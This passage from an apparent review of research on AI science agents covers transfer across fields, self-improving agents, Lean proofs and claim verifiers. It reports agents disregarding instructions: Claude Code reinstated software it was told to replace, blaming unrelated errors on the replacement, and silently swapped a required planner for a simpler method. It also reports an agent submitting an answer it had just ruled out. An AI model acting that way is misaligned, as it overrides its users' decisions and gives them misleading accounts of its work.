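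*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of control in Minecraft, a video game where players gather materials and craft tools. Agents attempted each target task after no practice, related practice, unrelated practice, or related practice in a shuffled order. Each kind of practice was allowed the same number of steps. The researchers also reset the game world before the target task, so an agent couldn't use an axe it had made during practice. Related practice brought no reliable benefit, and the one small gain depended on a single run. But the agents often failed to gather wood or craft basic items, which left their later skills untested.

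In *From Memory to Skills* (2026), agents that had practised in one domain before practising in a second did better in the second than agents that had practised only there. The gain averaged 3.93 percentage points and appeared in all six pairs of domains. But the agents that did better had practised in two domains instead of one, and without a control for the extra practice, it is hard to tell whether that explains the gain.

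Stored experience can also hurt performance when the new tasks are of the same kind as the old ones. *XferAgent* (2026) compared several ways of storing experience on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the base model, an agent with no memory scored 48.2%. Every competing memory method scored lower than that, while XferAgent's own method scored 52.2%.

### Self-improving agents in four sciences

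In *RecurSciBench* (November 2026), Xu, Qin and colleagues tested transfer on scientific data. They used four agent systems that revise their own notes, prompts, tools or code, all with GLM-5.3-Flash as a fixed base model. Each system practised on 38 modelling tasks from physics, chemistry, the life sciences, and Earth and space sciences. The researchers then froze each system and compared it with its original version on 20 other tasks, five from each field.

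They scored each result as

$$q = \frac{e_{\text{ref}}}{e_{\text{ref}} + e},$$

where $e$ is how far the agent's result falls short of a perfect one, and $e_{\text{ref}}$ is the same distance for a reference solution. Matching the reference scores 0.5, and a perfect result scores 1. An agent with twice the reference's error scores 0.33. The table shows the average percentage change in score after practice.

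| System | Overall | Physics | Life sciences | Earth and space | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | +1.42% | +4.83% | −1.82% | +0.08% | +2.61% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | +1.05% | +4.70% | +0.52% | +0.59% | −1.62% |
| HyperAgents | −1.64% | −1.14% | −3.03% | −0.78% | −1.60% |
| SIA-H | −3.34% | −5.56% | −1.47% | −2.15% | −4.19% |

The same practice made EvoScientist better at physics and worse at the life sciences. It improved overall, even though it got worse on 11 tasks and better on nine.

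Most of these changes are small compared with the variation between runs. EvoScientist's average score rose from 0.505 to 0.511, with standard errors of 0.006 and 0.004. None of the four overall changes reaches two standard errors. Some changes within a field are clearer, such as HyperAgents' fall from 0.499 to 0.484 in the life sciences, which is more than three standard errors.

Xu and colleagues also had each system practise on one field at a time, and on data-analysis tasks instead of modelling. This produced 24 new versions in all, half of which did worse overall than the originals. Practising in the field being tested made little difference. Averaged over the four systems, practice on one field's modelling tasks changed scores by +0.6% in that field and by +0.1% in the other three. The amount of practice was similar for every field, so this comparison roughly controls for effort and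 suggests that the agents learned little that was specific to a field.

EvoScientist improved overall in all six of its versions and SIA-H got worse in all six, but luck may explain part of SIA-H's decline. Each system's six versions are compared with a single measurement of its original version, so a lucky score there would make every later version look worse, and SIA-H had the highest original score of the four systems. The study also covers only one base model.

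### A rule against overfitting that chose the wrong model

HyperAgents' losses in the life sciences came partly from a rule to submit the simplest model when several score within one standard error of the best. The rule looked sensible, and statisticians have long used a similar one. Agents use cross-validation to guard against overfitting, which happens when a model learns the noise in its training data as well as the pattern. They repeatedly hold back part of the data, train on the rest and test on the part they held back. HyperAgents saved its rule after finding that cross-validation had made some models look better than they were on its practice tasks.

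One new task was to estimate the flow of carbon dioxide for every half-hour of 2018 from that year's weather, using data from 2015 to 2017. HyperAgents held back one year at a time for testing, which gave only three results per model. With so few results, the standard error is large and many models count as tied.

Suppose the best model's errors in the three years are 1.8, 2.0 and 2.5. The average is 2.1 and the standard error is 0.21, so any simpler model with an average error below 2.31, such as 2.25, would be preferred. With 30 years of data and the same spread, the standard error would be 0.07 and the model at 2.25 would be rejected.

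In the real task, the simplest candidate was a climatology, the historical average for each month and time of day. It ignores the weather data that the task supplied as the basis for the estimates. Two of the three runs submitted the climatology, and the third averaged it with a model that used the weather. All three scored below every run of the original HyperAgents, which had fitted decision trees to the weather data.

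The saved rule had no condition about how many test results it needs. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) lists this among the common mistakes in stored experience. When the agent writes down an observation, it leaves out the conditions or overstates the certainty. The same mistake occurs when a summary of a study omits that the finding was in mice.

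Other rules carried over well. While practising on chemistry, EvoScientist saved an instruction to make its validation resemble the final test. Two of the physics tasks required predictions beyond the observed range, and in five of the six runs on them, the agent validated its models on the same kind of forward prediction. On one of these tasks, predicting how a layered material would respond later in a strength test, all three runs beat every run of the original agent. EvoScientist's physics score rose from 0.505 to 0.541 after chemistry practice, while its chemistry score didn't change.

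EvoScientist's instruction helps the agent find out what works on the new task, while HyperAgents' rule settles the choice in advance, using a preference that suited the old tasks. This difference may help predict which lessons are safe to reuse, but Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate results they already had, so the cases can't show how often either kind of rule helps.

*GDPevo* (2026) gives some support from business tasks. Instructions that agents wrote from worked examples in one domain lowered scores in another domain in five of six pairings, by up to 5.0 points. Instructions based on feedback on the agent's own attempts carried over better. Practice on software for managing a company's resources raised scores in finance by 6.5 points, almost as much as in the practised domain (6.6).

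*Hyperagents* (2026) tested whether agents can carry over their method of improving themselves to a new task. Agents that had learned to improve at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots then moved to grading mathematics. They scored 0.640, compared with 0.610 for agents that started from scratch. The confidence intervals mostly overlap (0.550 to 0.720 and 0.510 to 0.680), so the results don't establish whether the earlier practice helped.

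### Equations from a related system

*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) measures the transfer of one piece of knowledge. The benchmark consists of simulated systems, called worlds, each governed by hidden equations. An agent runs experiments within a limited budget and writes a program containing the equations it proposes, and separate software fits the coefficients. The agent solves a world if its program predicts the world's behavior accurately enough under new conditions, including interventions and much longer runs.

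To test transfer, Ji and colleagues built worlds in sets of three. The first world and the related world share a mechanism, but it acts on different variables in each. The control world is the same as the related world, except that a different mechanism replaces the shared one. Nine models, including GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, worked on four such sets. After a model had investigated the first world, new copies of the model investigated the other two. Each copy started with no program, the program the model had written for the first world, or the first world's true program.

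| Starting point | Solved the related world | Solved the control world |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 4 of 35 | 1 of 35 |
| The model's own program | 6 of 35 | 0 of 35 |
| The true program | 10 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

The model's own program helped only when it was right. In the six studies where the model had solved the first world, agents that started from its program solved the related world five times, compared with twice for agents that started with nothing. In the other 29 studies, agents that started from the program solved the related world once, compared with twice for agents that started with nothing.

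These counts are too small to establish much. The 95% intervals for solving the related world overlap (5–26% with no program and 16–44% with the true one), and the difference between four and six successes could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger when Ji and colleagues pool the results. Agents with a correct program, whether their own or the true one, solved the related world in 15 of 42 attempts, and agents without one in 5 of 64. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 500. In the control world, the counts were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64.

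All 106 attempts at related worlds involve only four sets of worlds, however, and half of the successes with the true program came from one set. The true program beat a fresh start in each set, but four sets can't represent the many ways two real systems might resemble each other.

The study also can't measure negative transfer well. Agents without a program solved the control world only once in 35 attempts, so a misleading program could hardly lower their success rate. An easier control world would show whether agents give up a familiar mechanism when it doesn't apply. In real research, an agent also wouldn't know whether its old program was correct or whether the new system shared its mechanism.

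### A tool library that needed few additions

Tools have transferred better. *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts with no tools and writes them in Python as it needs them. In January 2026, the agent, running on Gemini 3 Pro, worked through the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test that covers many academic subjects, and ended with only 97 tools. Li and colleagues then gave the agent those tools for four other benchmarks.

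| Benchmark | New tools without the library | New tools with the library | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (DeepSearchQA) | 34 | 23 | 73.5% | 74.6% |
| Financial research (FinSearchComp) | 18 | 8 | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| Science questions in Chinese (xbench-ScienceQA) | 13 | 0 | 76.5% | 80.2% |
| Web research in Chinese (xbench-DeepSearch) | 16 | 0 | 59.7% | 60.6% |

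The library reduced the agent's work and didn't lower its accuracy on any benchmark. Most of the accuracy gains are small enough that chance could explain them. The zeros also overstate what the original library could do, because the agent took the benchmarks in sequence and could use tools it had added earlier.

In a separate test of GPT-5 agents on 200 questions, those that kept their tools got 47.5–51.5% right, while one that wrote new code for each question got 40.0%. The new code ran successfully only 82% of the time, compared with over 99% for the saved tools. This shows that reusing working code helps, but not that moving it between fields does.

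The agent's most-used tools were general, such as searching the web, fetching a page's text and evaluating a mathematical expression, and they make few assumptions about the subject. When the questions in Humanity's Last Exam turned from mathematics to the social sciences and other subjects, the agent wrote a burst of new tools, so the library had gaps even within one test. All five benchmarks consist of questions with known answers. A research project in condensed-matter physics might need simulation software that search and calculation tools can't replace.

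In *Beyond Static Tools*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied more specialised tools by moving a library built for materials science to chemistry and physics. Their system looks for an old tool whose description resembles the current step, and writes a new one if nothing is similar enough. It also deletes rarely used tools when the library gets too large. The researchers treat less reuse of the old tools as a good sign, as long as some remain in use, because irrelevant tools can cause negative transfer. Matching by description is risky because two formulas can have similar descriptions but hold under different conditions. The main experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now obsolete.

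### Falling back on familiar software

An agent can reuse the wrong method even if nobody gave it a library or notes. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked agents to carry four machine-learning ideas from proposal to finished paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the work, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, did the programming. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper accepted by Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research with AI systems as first authors.

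The agents kept returning to software that was presumably common in their training text, even when their instructions told them to use something else:

- One project needed a program that simulates the card game Hanabi. Claude Code kept installing a well-known version that nobody maintains any more. After Trehan and Chopra told it to use another, it blamed unrelated errors on the replacement and restored the old one.
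- Claude Code gave a cloud service access to local files with an outdated command, although its instructions included the current documentation.
- It loaded a dataset using the standard column names "Prompt" and "Response" and ignored the names that the dataset actually used.

Trehan and Chopra moved decisions about libraries and datasets to a later stage and supplied documentation for the chosen software. This helped, but the agent still went back to old versions after an error, so an error message could make it undo a correct choice.

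The agents did the same with research methods. One project was supposed to combine a model of an uncertain environment with a planner that searches through possible futures. The program completed less than 1% of its training in an hour, and Claude Code replaced the planner with a simpler, standard method called actor-critic. The new code ran much faster but no longer tested the original idea. The newer models in *NatureBench* likewise often fell back on ordinary supervised prediction.

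Four projects with one main run each can't show how often this happens, and the models date from 2025. But machine learning is one of the fields that training text covers best. In a field with less documentation, an agent may have fewer good examples to override its habits, and its user may be less likely to notice an outdated method.

### Scaffolds and written instructions

Scaffolds can also be too specialised to reuse. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), early scaffolds gave one agent detailed instructions for planning and using tools, and often didn't transfer well to other agent systems or to later generations of the same base model. One likely reason is that developers write such instructions to get around a particular model's weaknesses, which the next model may not have.

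More recent scaffolds have done better. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a scaffold that improved itself while running on Gemini 3 Flash. On ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation programming contests, the gains carried over to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the improved scaffold, above the 1796 that Fable 5 reached with the original one. The gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, and for Fable 5, the strongest model there, the change was within one standard error. These results concern a change of model, and both benchmarks score programs automatically, so they don't show that a scaffold tuned on programming would help in medicine.

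Many teams now put part of the scaffold into "skills", short text files with instructions for an agent on how to do a task. *WikiSkill* (2026) found that skills written from one model's experience can help another model. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 33.0% to 67.5% with skills from a much smaller Qwen model. Skills that contained general procedures transferred to other models, while workarounds for one model's problems could lower another model's performance.

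Google DeepMind presents skills as a way to pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists build up over years, such as how to get a cell line to grow. Base models lack it because it is missing from papers and textbooks. Skills written for one field don't contain the tacit knowledge of another, so when an agent moves to a new field, someone who has worked there has to supply it.

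## Fields where an agent can and cannot test its own work

An agent that brings the wrong rule or method into a new field can still recover if it soon gets evidence that its result is wrong. An agent writing software gets that evidence within seconds from a failed test, but one looking for the causes of depression in survey data may never find out that its answer is wrong. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that this difference makes success in programming a poor guide to success in the empirical sciences.

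### The argument from self-testing

Their argument, from April 2026, has six steps:

1. A test rules out an explanation only if competing explanations predict different results.
2. In software, running the program is such a test. The agent can run each version against a specification, and every failure eliminates a wrong program.
3. In an empirical science, only nature can eliminate wrong explanations, through experiments, controls and replications.
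4. An agent that analyses data has no access to experiments. It can change how it cleans the data or which statistical model it fits, but the measurements stay the same.
5. Many of those choices are defensible, so further analysis tends to add explanations that fit the data and seldom removes any.
6. Agents make such analyses almost free, and journals favour positive results, so claims will accumulate faster than anyone can test them.

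Fa and Culjak conclude that people should treat an agent's output in these sciences as a hypothesis until experiments confirm it. They also want every claim to come with the agent's best attempt to refute it, since agents have made such attempts easy too.

To illustrate the fifth step, they gave two agents the same US health survey from 2017–2018. They told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both agents had to use defensible methods but could choose which people to include and what to adjust for, and each found the result it was told to find.

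| Instruction | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 points | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no link | +0.005 points | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Fa and Culjak report them in different units, and after conversion to the same unit, the second agent's interval includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent measured the effect less precisely and didn't rule out the small effect that the first one found. But someone who read only "significant association" in one report and "no evidence of an association" in the other would think they disagreed. The demonstration also can't show how often an agent with a neutral question would go wrong, because each agent was told to reach a particular answer.

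Selective reporting is a danger even without such orders. If an agent tries 20 independent analyses of data that contain no effect, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. Analyses of the same dataset overlap, so the real chance is lower. But a reader who sees only the successful analysis can't tell how many others the agent tried first.

An agent can rule out wrong explanations without running experiments. Astronomers can't experiment on stars, but a new observation can refute a theory that made a definite prediction about it. A fixed dataset can also refute a claim if the agent sets part of the data aside before it starts, or works out a consequence of the claim that nobody has checked. In each case, the agent needs a result that it could not have fitted in advance. Such results are much easier to get in some fields than in others.

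### Computer-checked proofs

In mathematics, an agent can test its work decisively using only a computer. It writes its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a program checks that every step follows from the previous ones.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and outside experts certified it within a day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran it through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two other tools confirmed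 that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched the standard statement of the hypothesis. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands the proof yet, but the check didn't require anyone to understand it.

Quick checking also makes a high failure rate tolerable. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and, in October, published 722 manuscripts by the model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, or about one family for every 11 problems. A laboratory that needed a month to test each idea could not work this way.

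However, only some of those manuscripts went through a checker. About 45% have Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. OpenAI has retracted three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

A correct Lean proof can also prove something other than what the paper says. The same blog post counts about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem (quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026). One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered more.

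OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, includes a paper and Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even if the code is correct, it doesn't verify a different proof in the paper. Finding this kind of mismatch takes someone who can read both the code and the mathematics.

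### Simulations

Agents can test their work in computational science almost as quickly as in mathematics. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that agents can verify and replicate results in theoretical and computational fields without further physical resources. But a simulation can refute only claims about the simulation itself. Google DeepMind makes this point about AlphaEvolve, its agent that generates many candidate solutions and keeps the highest-scoring ones. If AlphaEvolve finds a promising catalyst, chemists still have to make it and measure how well it works.

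Agents also don't always use the tests they have. Eulig's agents could easily have rerun their particle detector at another distance, which would have exposed their mistake.

In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) tested this more broadly for ARIA, a British research funding agency. They built five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules that differ from the laws of nature on Earth. The agents had up to 24 hours in each world and could test their guesses with its instruments. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every rule in the world about cause and effect, where GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither agent found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, physics or genetics world.

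These scores are generous because Rowstron and Chadha counted only the best of three runs and didn't deduct points for false rules. So even when they got an immediate answer to every question, two strong models missed at least two rules in three of the five fields.

### Laboratory and observational science

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes each test in biomedicine as slow, costly and only partly informative. If a drug doesn't reduce scarring in liver cells, the hypothesis may be wrong, the dose may have been too low, or the cells may have been in poor condition. An agent could drop a good idea by treating the failure as a refutation, but it will never drop a bad one if it always blames the experiment.

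In a case that Google DeepMind describes, only testing could show which of five candidate drugs for liver fibrosis worked. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs based on his reading of the literature and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis. Five drugs are too few to compare the agent with the expert.

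Fa and Culjak expect automated laboratories to eventually close this gap by letting agents design and run their own experiments. But Google DeepMind notes that such laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields, and that cells still take time to grow. Automated laboratories would also do little for a field that relies on records of past events, where an agent may have to wait years for new data.

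### Eight domains and 25,000 runs

An agent that can run a test still has to act on the result. Ríos-García and colleagues studied this in April 2026 with more than 25,000 runs in eight domains:

- Four domains required agents to carry out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building model surfaces for catalysis research, predicting the properties of materials with machine learning, and operating an atomic force microscope.
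- Three required them to form and test hypotheses: identifying a molecule from its spectra, identifying the ions in a solution, and working out the layout of a hidden network of resistors.
- Planning the synthesis of a molecule fell in between.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all now well behind the best models. Each ran in two simple scaffolds, ReAct and one that uses the model's built-in tool-calling format. Claude built every catalysis surface correctly but solved at most 28% of the hardest ion problems.

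Ríos-García and colleagues also examined the traces, the full records of what the agents wrote and did. They report that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%. In one trace, Claude proposed a molecule and simulated its spectrum. One signal in the simulation came from six hydrogen atoms, but the matching signal in the real spectrum came from three. Claude wrote that this ruled out the proposed molecule, but then submitted it as its final answer on the grounds that simulations can have errors.

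### How a tested model coded the traces

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three tested models, also coded the traces. It read them in overlapping stretches of 20 messages and labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on. On a second pass, it drew arrows between related steps, for example from a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicted. A program then searched the diagrams for predefined patterns. "Evidence non-uptake" is a piece of evidence with no arrow to anything that uses it. "Refutation-driven belief revision" is evidence that leads the agent to replace one hypothesis with another.

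| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Hypothesis never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Belief revised after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

(The paper's appendix also gives quite different figures in its text, such as revision in only 4% of Claude's traces. The ones in the table fit the main results much better.)

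The 68% figure is the share of traces in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Every tool output counts as evidence, even a list of files, so a long trace is likely to contain at least one unused item. This may be why the strongest model, which also made the most tool calls, looks worst on this measure. It may also be why agents ignored evidence in more traces when following a known procedure (82%) than when testing hypotheses (60%).

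The annotation method may push the figure up further. Claude was instructed to leave out any arrow it was unsure about, and each missing arrow can make a piece of evidence look unused. Three experts checked 25 traces and agreed with Claude on 95.7% of items and with each other on 92.6%. But they appear to have judged the labels and arrows Claude had produced, which wouldn't reveal any it had missed.

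The 26% figure covers all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so it doesn't measure how often agents revise a hypothesis when evidence contradicts it. In Claude's traces, revisions were more common than unresolved contradictions.

Claude may also have coded its own traces more favorably than those of the other models, which could have inflated its lead in revising beliefs. A model from another company could code the same traces to check this. Two human experts separately marked 773 traces from Claude and GPT-4o, and their results give some support to the general picture. The faults they marked most often included wrong reasoning and repeated tool calls that made no use of new information.

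### Knowledge, reasoning or scaffold

An agent may fail in a new field because it lacks the field's knowledge, because it reasons badly about evidence, or because its scaffold uses the model poorly. Ríos-García and colleagues tried to measure how much each contributes.

For each domain, they wrote questions that test knowledge and others that test reasoning. From the answers, they estimated each model's ability in that domain, using a standard formula from educational testing:

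$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the question, and $a$ how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The researchers then used the knowledge and reasoning scores, together with the domain, the scope of the task and the scaffold, to predict how often agents would succeed.

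| Factor | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Reasoning ability | 41.4% |
| Domain and scope of the task | 30.1% |
| Scaffold | 1.5% |
| Detail in the tool descriptions | 0.1% |

In the abstract, the base model as a whole accounts for the 41.4%, but in the body of the paper, reasoning ability alone does. In the appendix, knowledge and reasoning together account for 45.2%. If all these figures came from one calculation, knowledge would account for less than 4%. But they may come from different calculations, since the appendix also gives a different share for domain and scope, 32.5%.

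The analysis suggests that reasoning matters most, but it covered only three models, and those that knew more about a domain also tended to reason better about it. The analysis therefore can't reliably separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of knowledge.

Shares of variance also depend on what the researchers chose to compare. The three base models differed greatly in strength, while the two scaffolds were simple and similar, so the scaffold's share was bound to be small. But the scaffold made a large difference for GPT-OSS-120B, which built none of the catalysis surfaces correctly in ReAct and all of them in the tool-calling scaffold. Its score for predicting material properties was 0% in the first and 80% in the second. Badly formatted output affected 41% of the model's traces. None of the eight statistical models that Ríos-García and colleagues compared allows the scaffold's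 effect to differ between base models, so the scaffold's average share of 1.5% can hide cases like this.

They also started some agents partway through an earlier run, as an extreme form of help. In the machine-learning domain, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve results. In the hypothesis-testing domains where they tried this, agents improved only when they received almost the whole run. This is consistent with weak reasoning, but a nearly complete run may already contain most of the answer. Late steps from a failed run cut success in these domains to 12% or less. The information a scaffold gives the model can therefore matter a great deal, at least when it is wrong.

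The hidden resistor network tasks give clearer evidence for the reasoning explanation, because they need logic and arithmetic but almost no knowledge of a field. Claude solved 73% of them and GPT-4o solved none.

### Later tests with newer models

The closest follow-up studies use other tasks. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, November 2026) removed field knowledge altogether by simulating organisms with 20 invented genes. Each organism had one broken component, and agents had up to 31 experiments to find the fault. They had to name the fault before they could try a repair. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly named the fault in only 55% of them, and GPT-5.1 repaired 40% and correctly named the fault in 15%. A repair can work without a correct diagnosis because changing one gene may compensate for a fault in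 another.

The agents usually had the evidence they needed. Where experiments could distinguish the true fault from the alternatives, agents ran at least one that did so in 91% of sessions, but their diagnosis was right in only 30% of those sessions. More testing wouldn't necessarily have helped, since a simple program that blocked and boosted every gene identified the fault in only 10% of organisms.

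Gogleva and colleagues had all seven models read the same 43 experiment records, with different amounts of help, to find the step that failed.

| Help given with the record | Correct diagnoses, range across models |
|---|---|
| Two possible faults, and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| Two possible faults only | 51–74% |
| Neither | 37–77% |

The models could find the decisive experiment and interpret it when they knew what results each fault would produce. When they had to work this out themselves, the weakest did about as well as guessing between the two faults. This is strong evidence of a reasoning failure that doesn't depend on missing field knowledge, although all seven models are older than the current best.

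Ordinary scientific knowledge is also useless in Rowstron and Chadha's worlds, where newer models scored much higher than older ones in the same scaffold, as the reasoning explanation predicts. In a separate materials-design task, they gave agents extra abilities, such as writing code or remembering strategies from earlier runs, and found little automatic benefit.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (July 2026) gives some support to the scaffold explanation. It describes an agent with a planning scaffold that spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. The agent revised its beliefs, sometimes up and sometimes down, when it followed a protocol that went from hypothesis to test, evidence and belief. This doesn't show that its conclusions improved, because a protocol that requires written updates will naturally produce them. But it does count against the view of Ríos-García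 and colleagues, who tested only two simple scaffolds, that scaffolds can't repair these habits.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What should happen with stronger models | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field knowledge | They improve in fields that their training covers better and still fail in obscure ones | Supplying the missing facts removes most of the failures |
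| Weak reasoning | They improve in all fields, including invented ones | Failures persist when the model has all the facts and a good scaffold |
| Poor scaffolds | They improve little until developers change the scaffold | The same model does much better when its scaffold makes it compare predictions |

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying all three factors on the same tasks: the strength of the model, whether it has a specialist's notes on the field, and whether it runs in a simple scaffold or one that makes the agent state what each hypothesis predicts. The tasks would have to come from several real fields, because an invented world can't show how much real knowledge helps.

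Given the results in mathematics, it is hard to argue that the best models reason badly in general, but they may still reason badly about uncertain evidence. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. If it does extend, the next models should be much better at tasks like identifying ions, but if it depends on training with automatic checkers, most progress will be in the fields that have them.

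The three explanations also overlap at the step where Gogleva and colleagues found the failure. In a field with a good simulator, a scaffold could calculate what each hypothesis predicts, and the model would only have to compare the predictions with the results. Without a simulator, the agent has to derive the predictions from what it knows. If it has never learned what else can make a material's resistance fall, it can't work out what results those other causes would produce, however well it reasons.

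## Verifiers and their accuracy in new fields

Outside mathematics, an agent rarely has anything like Lean to check its claims. The nearest automatic substitute is a verifier, a model or procedure that judges whether evidence supports a claim. Most verifiers are trained models, so their accuracy can drop in a new field along with the agent's.

### From a paragraph to a verdict

A typical verifier works in four steps:

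1. It splits the text into atomic claims.
2. It retrieves evidence for each claim.
3. It labels each claim as supported, refuted or undecided.
4. It combines the labels into a verdict on the original sentence or paragraph.

*SciClaims* (Ortega and Gómez-Pérez, 2025) describes a biomedical system that does the first three with a small Llama 3 model and a search index. Another language model judged only 47% of the extracted claims to be well formed. The most common fault was that a claim made no sense without the surrounding text. Better instructions and a second pass to rewrite each claim raised the figure to 76%.

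The index holds 4.7 million abstracts, each with at least three highly influential citations, so a new or little-cited paper can't serve as evidence. The interface also hides undecided claims. In a field with few abstracts in the index, most claims could be hidden, and a user might mistake the few that remain for the whole result.

In the last step, a sentence usually counts as supported only if every part of it is supported. This makes the verifier strict. If it labels each part correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will accept a true five-part sentence only 77% of the time ($0.95^5$), but it will reject a five-part sentence with one false part 96% of the time.

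Splitting can also create claims that nobody made. In *Reasoning-CV*, Zheng and Lee (2025) give the example of a sentence saying that Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost all their international matches. GPT-4o split off the claim that Ronaldo has a team. If the evidence doesn't mention that he has one, the whole sentence fails the check. In their tests, splitting lowered the score of MiniCheck-7B, a model trained to check claims against documents, from 67.0 to 53.1 on claims that combine four facts. They trained their own model to reason through the whole claim at once.

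### Small classifiers and language-model judges

A team can label pairs of claims and evidence with a small classifier or a general language model. The classifier learns from thousands of labelled pairs and outputs a probability for each label. The language model needs only a prompt and can output an explanation with its label.

Ortega and Gómez-Pérez compared classifiers with a language model on three datasets. They trained the classifiers on each dataset before testing them on it, but did not train the language model on any of the three.

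| Verifier | General claims (FEVER) | Climate (CLIMATE-FEVER) | Biomedicine (SciFact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a small classifier | 0.915 | 0.455 | 0.522 |
| MultiVerS, a classifier for scientific claims | 0.938 | 0.637 | 0.730 |
| SciClaims, a prompted language model | 0.647 | 0.596 | 0.679 |

MultiVerS scored 29 F1 points higher than the language model on the general claims in FEVER but only four or five points higher on scientific claims, probably because FEVER has far more training examples. A team entering a new field usually has few or no labelled examples, which favours the language model.

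Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that DeBERTa, a classifier with 184 million parameters, scored claims in short biographies about as well as language models did, or better. They report that it used over 100 times less computation. Their table implies a factor of about 30 for a single pass, so the larger figure may count the five answers they averaged from each language model. Larger language models weren't reliably better than smaller ones at scoring claims. But each biography came with the right Wikipedia page, and checking a birthplace against it takes little specialist knowledge.

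### SciFact and evidence for a special case

Much of the research on scientific verifiers uses SciFact, a dataset from 2020. Its makers took sentences that cite papers and rewrote them as standalone claims, mostly in biology and medicine. They then checked the claims against the cited abstracts. A system has to find the relevant abstracts among about 5,000 and decide whether each one supports or refutes the claim. All other abstracts get the label "not enough information".

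Two years later, *SCIFACT-OPEN* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) kept 279 of the claims and enlarged the collection to 500,000 abstracts. The F1 scores of five systems fell by 16 to 32 points. The subject was the same, but irrelevant abstracts were far more common, which is a prior shift.

The systems' training data determined how they failed. VerT5erini, trained without additional irrelevant abstracts, had 67% recall but only 25% precision on the large collection. MultiVerS, trained on 20 irrelevant abstracts for every relevant one, had 41% recall and 74% precision. The two performed much more similarly on the small collection. The exact scores are uncertain because annotators read only the 732 pairs to which four of the systems gave the highest confidence scores. Leaving out the pairs a system had contributed lowered its F1 by about 15% in three of the four cases.

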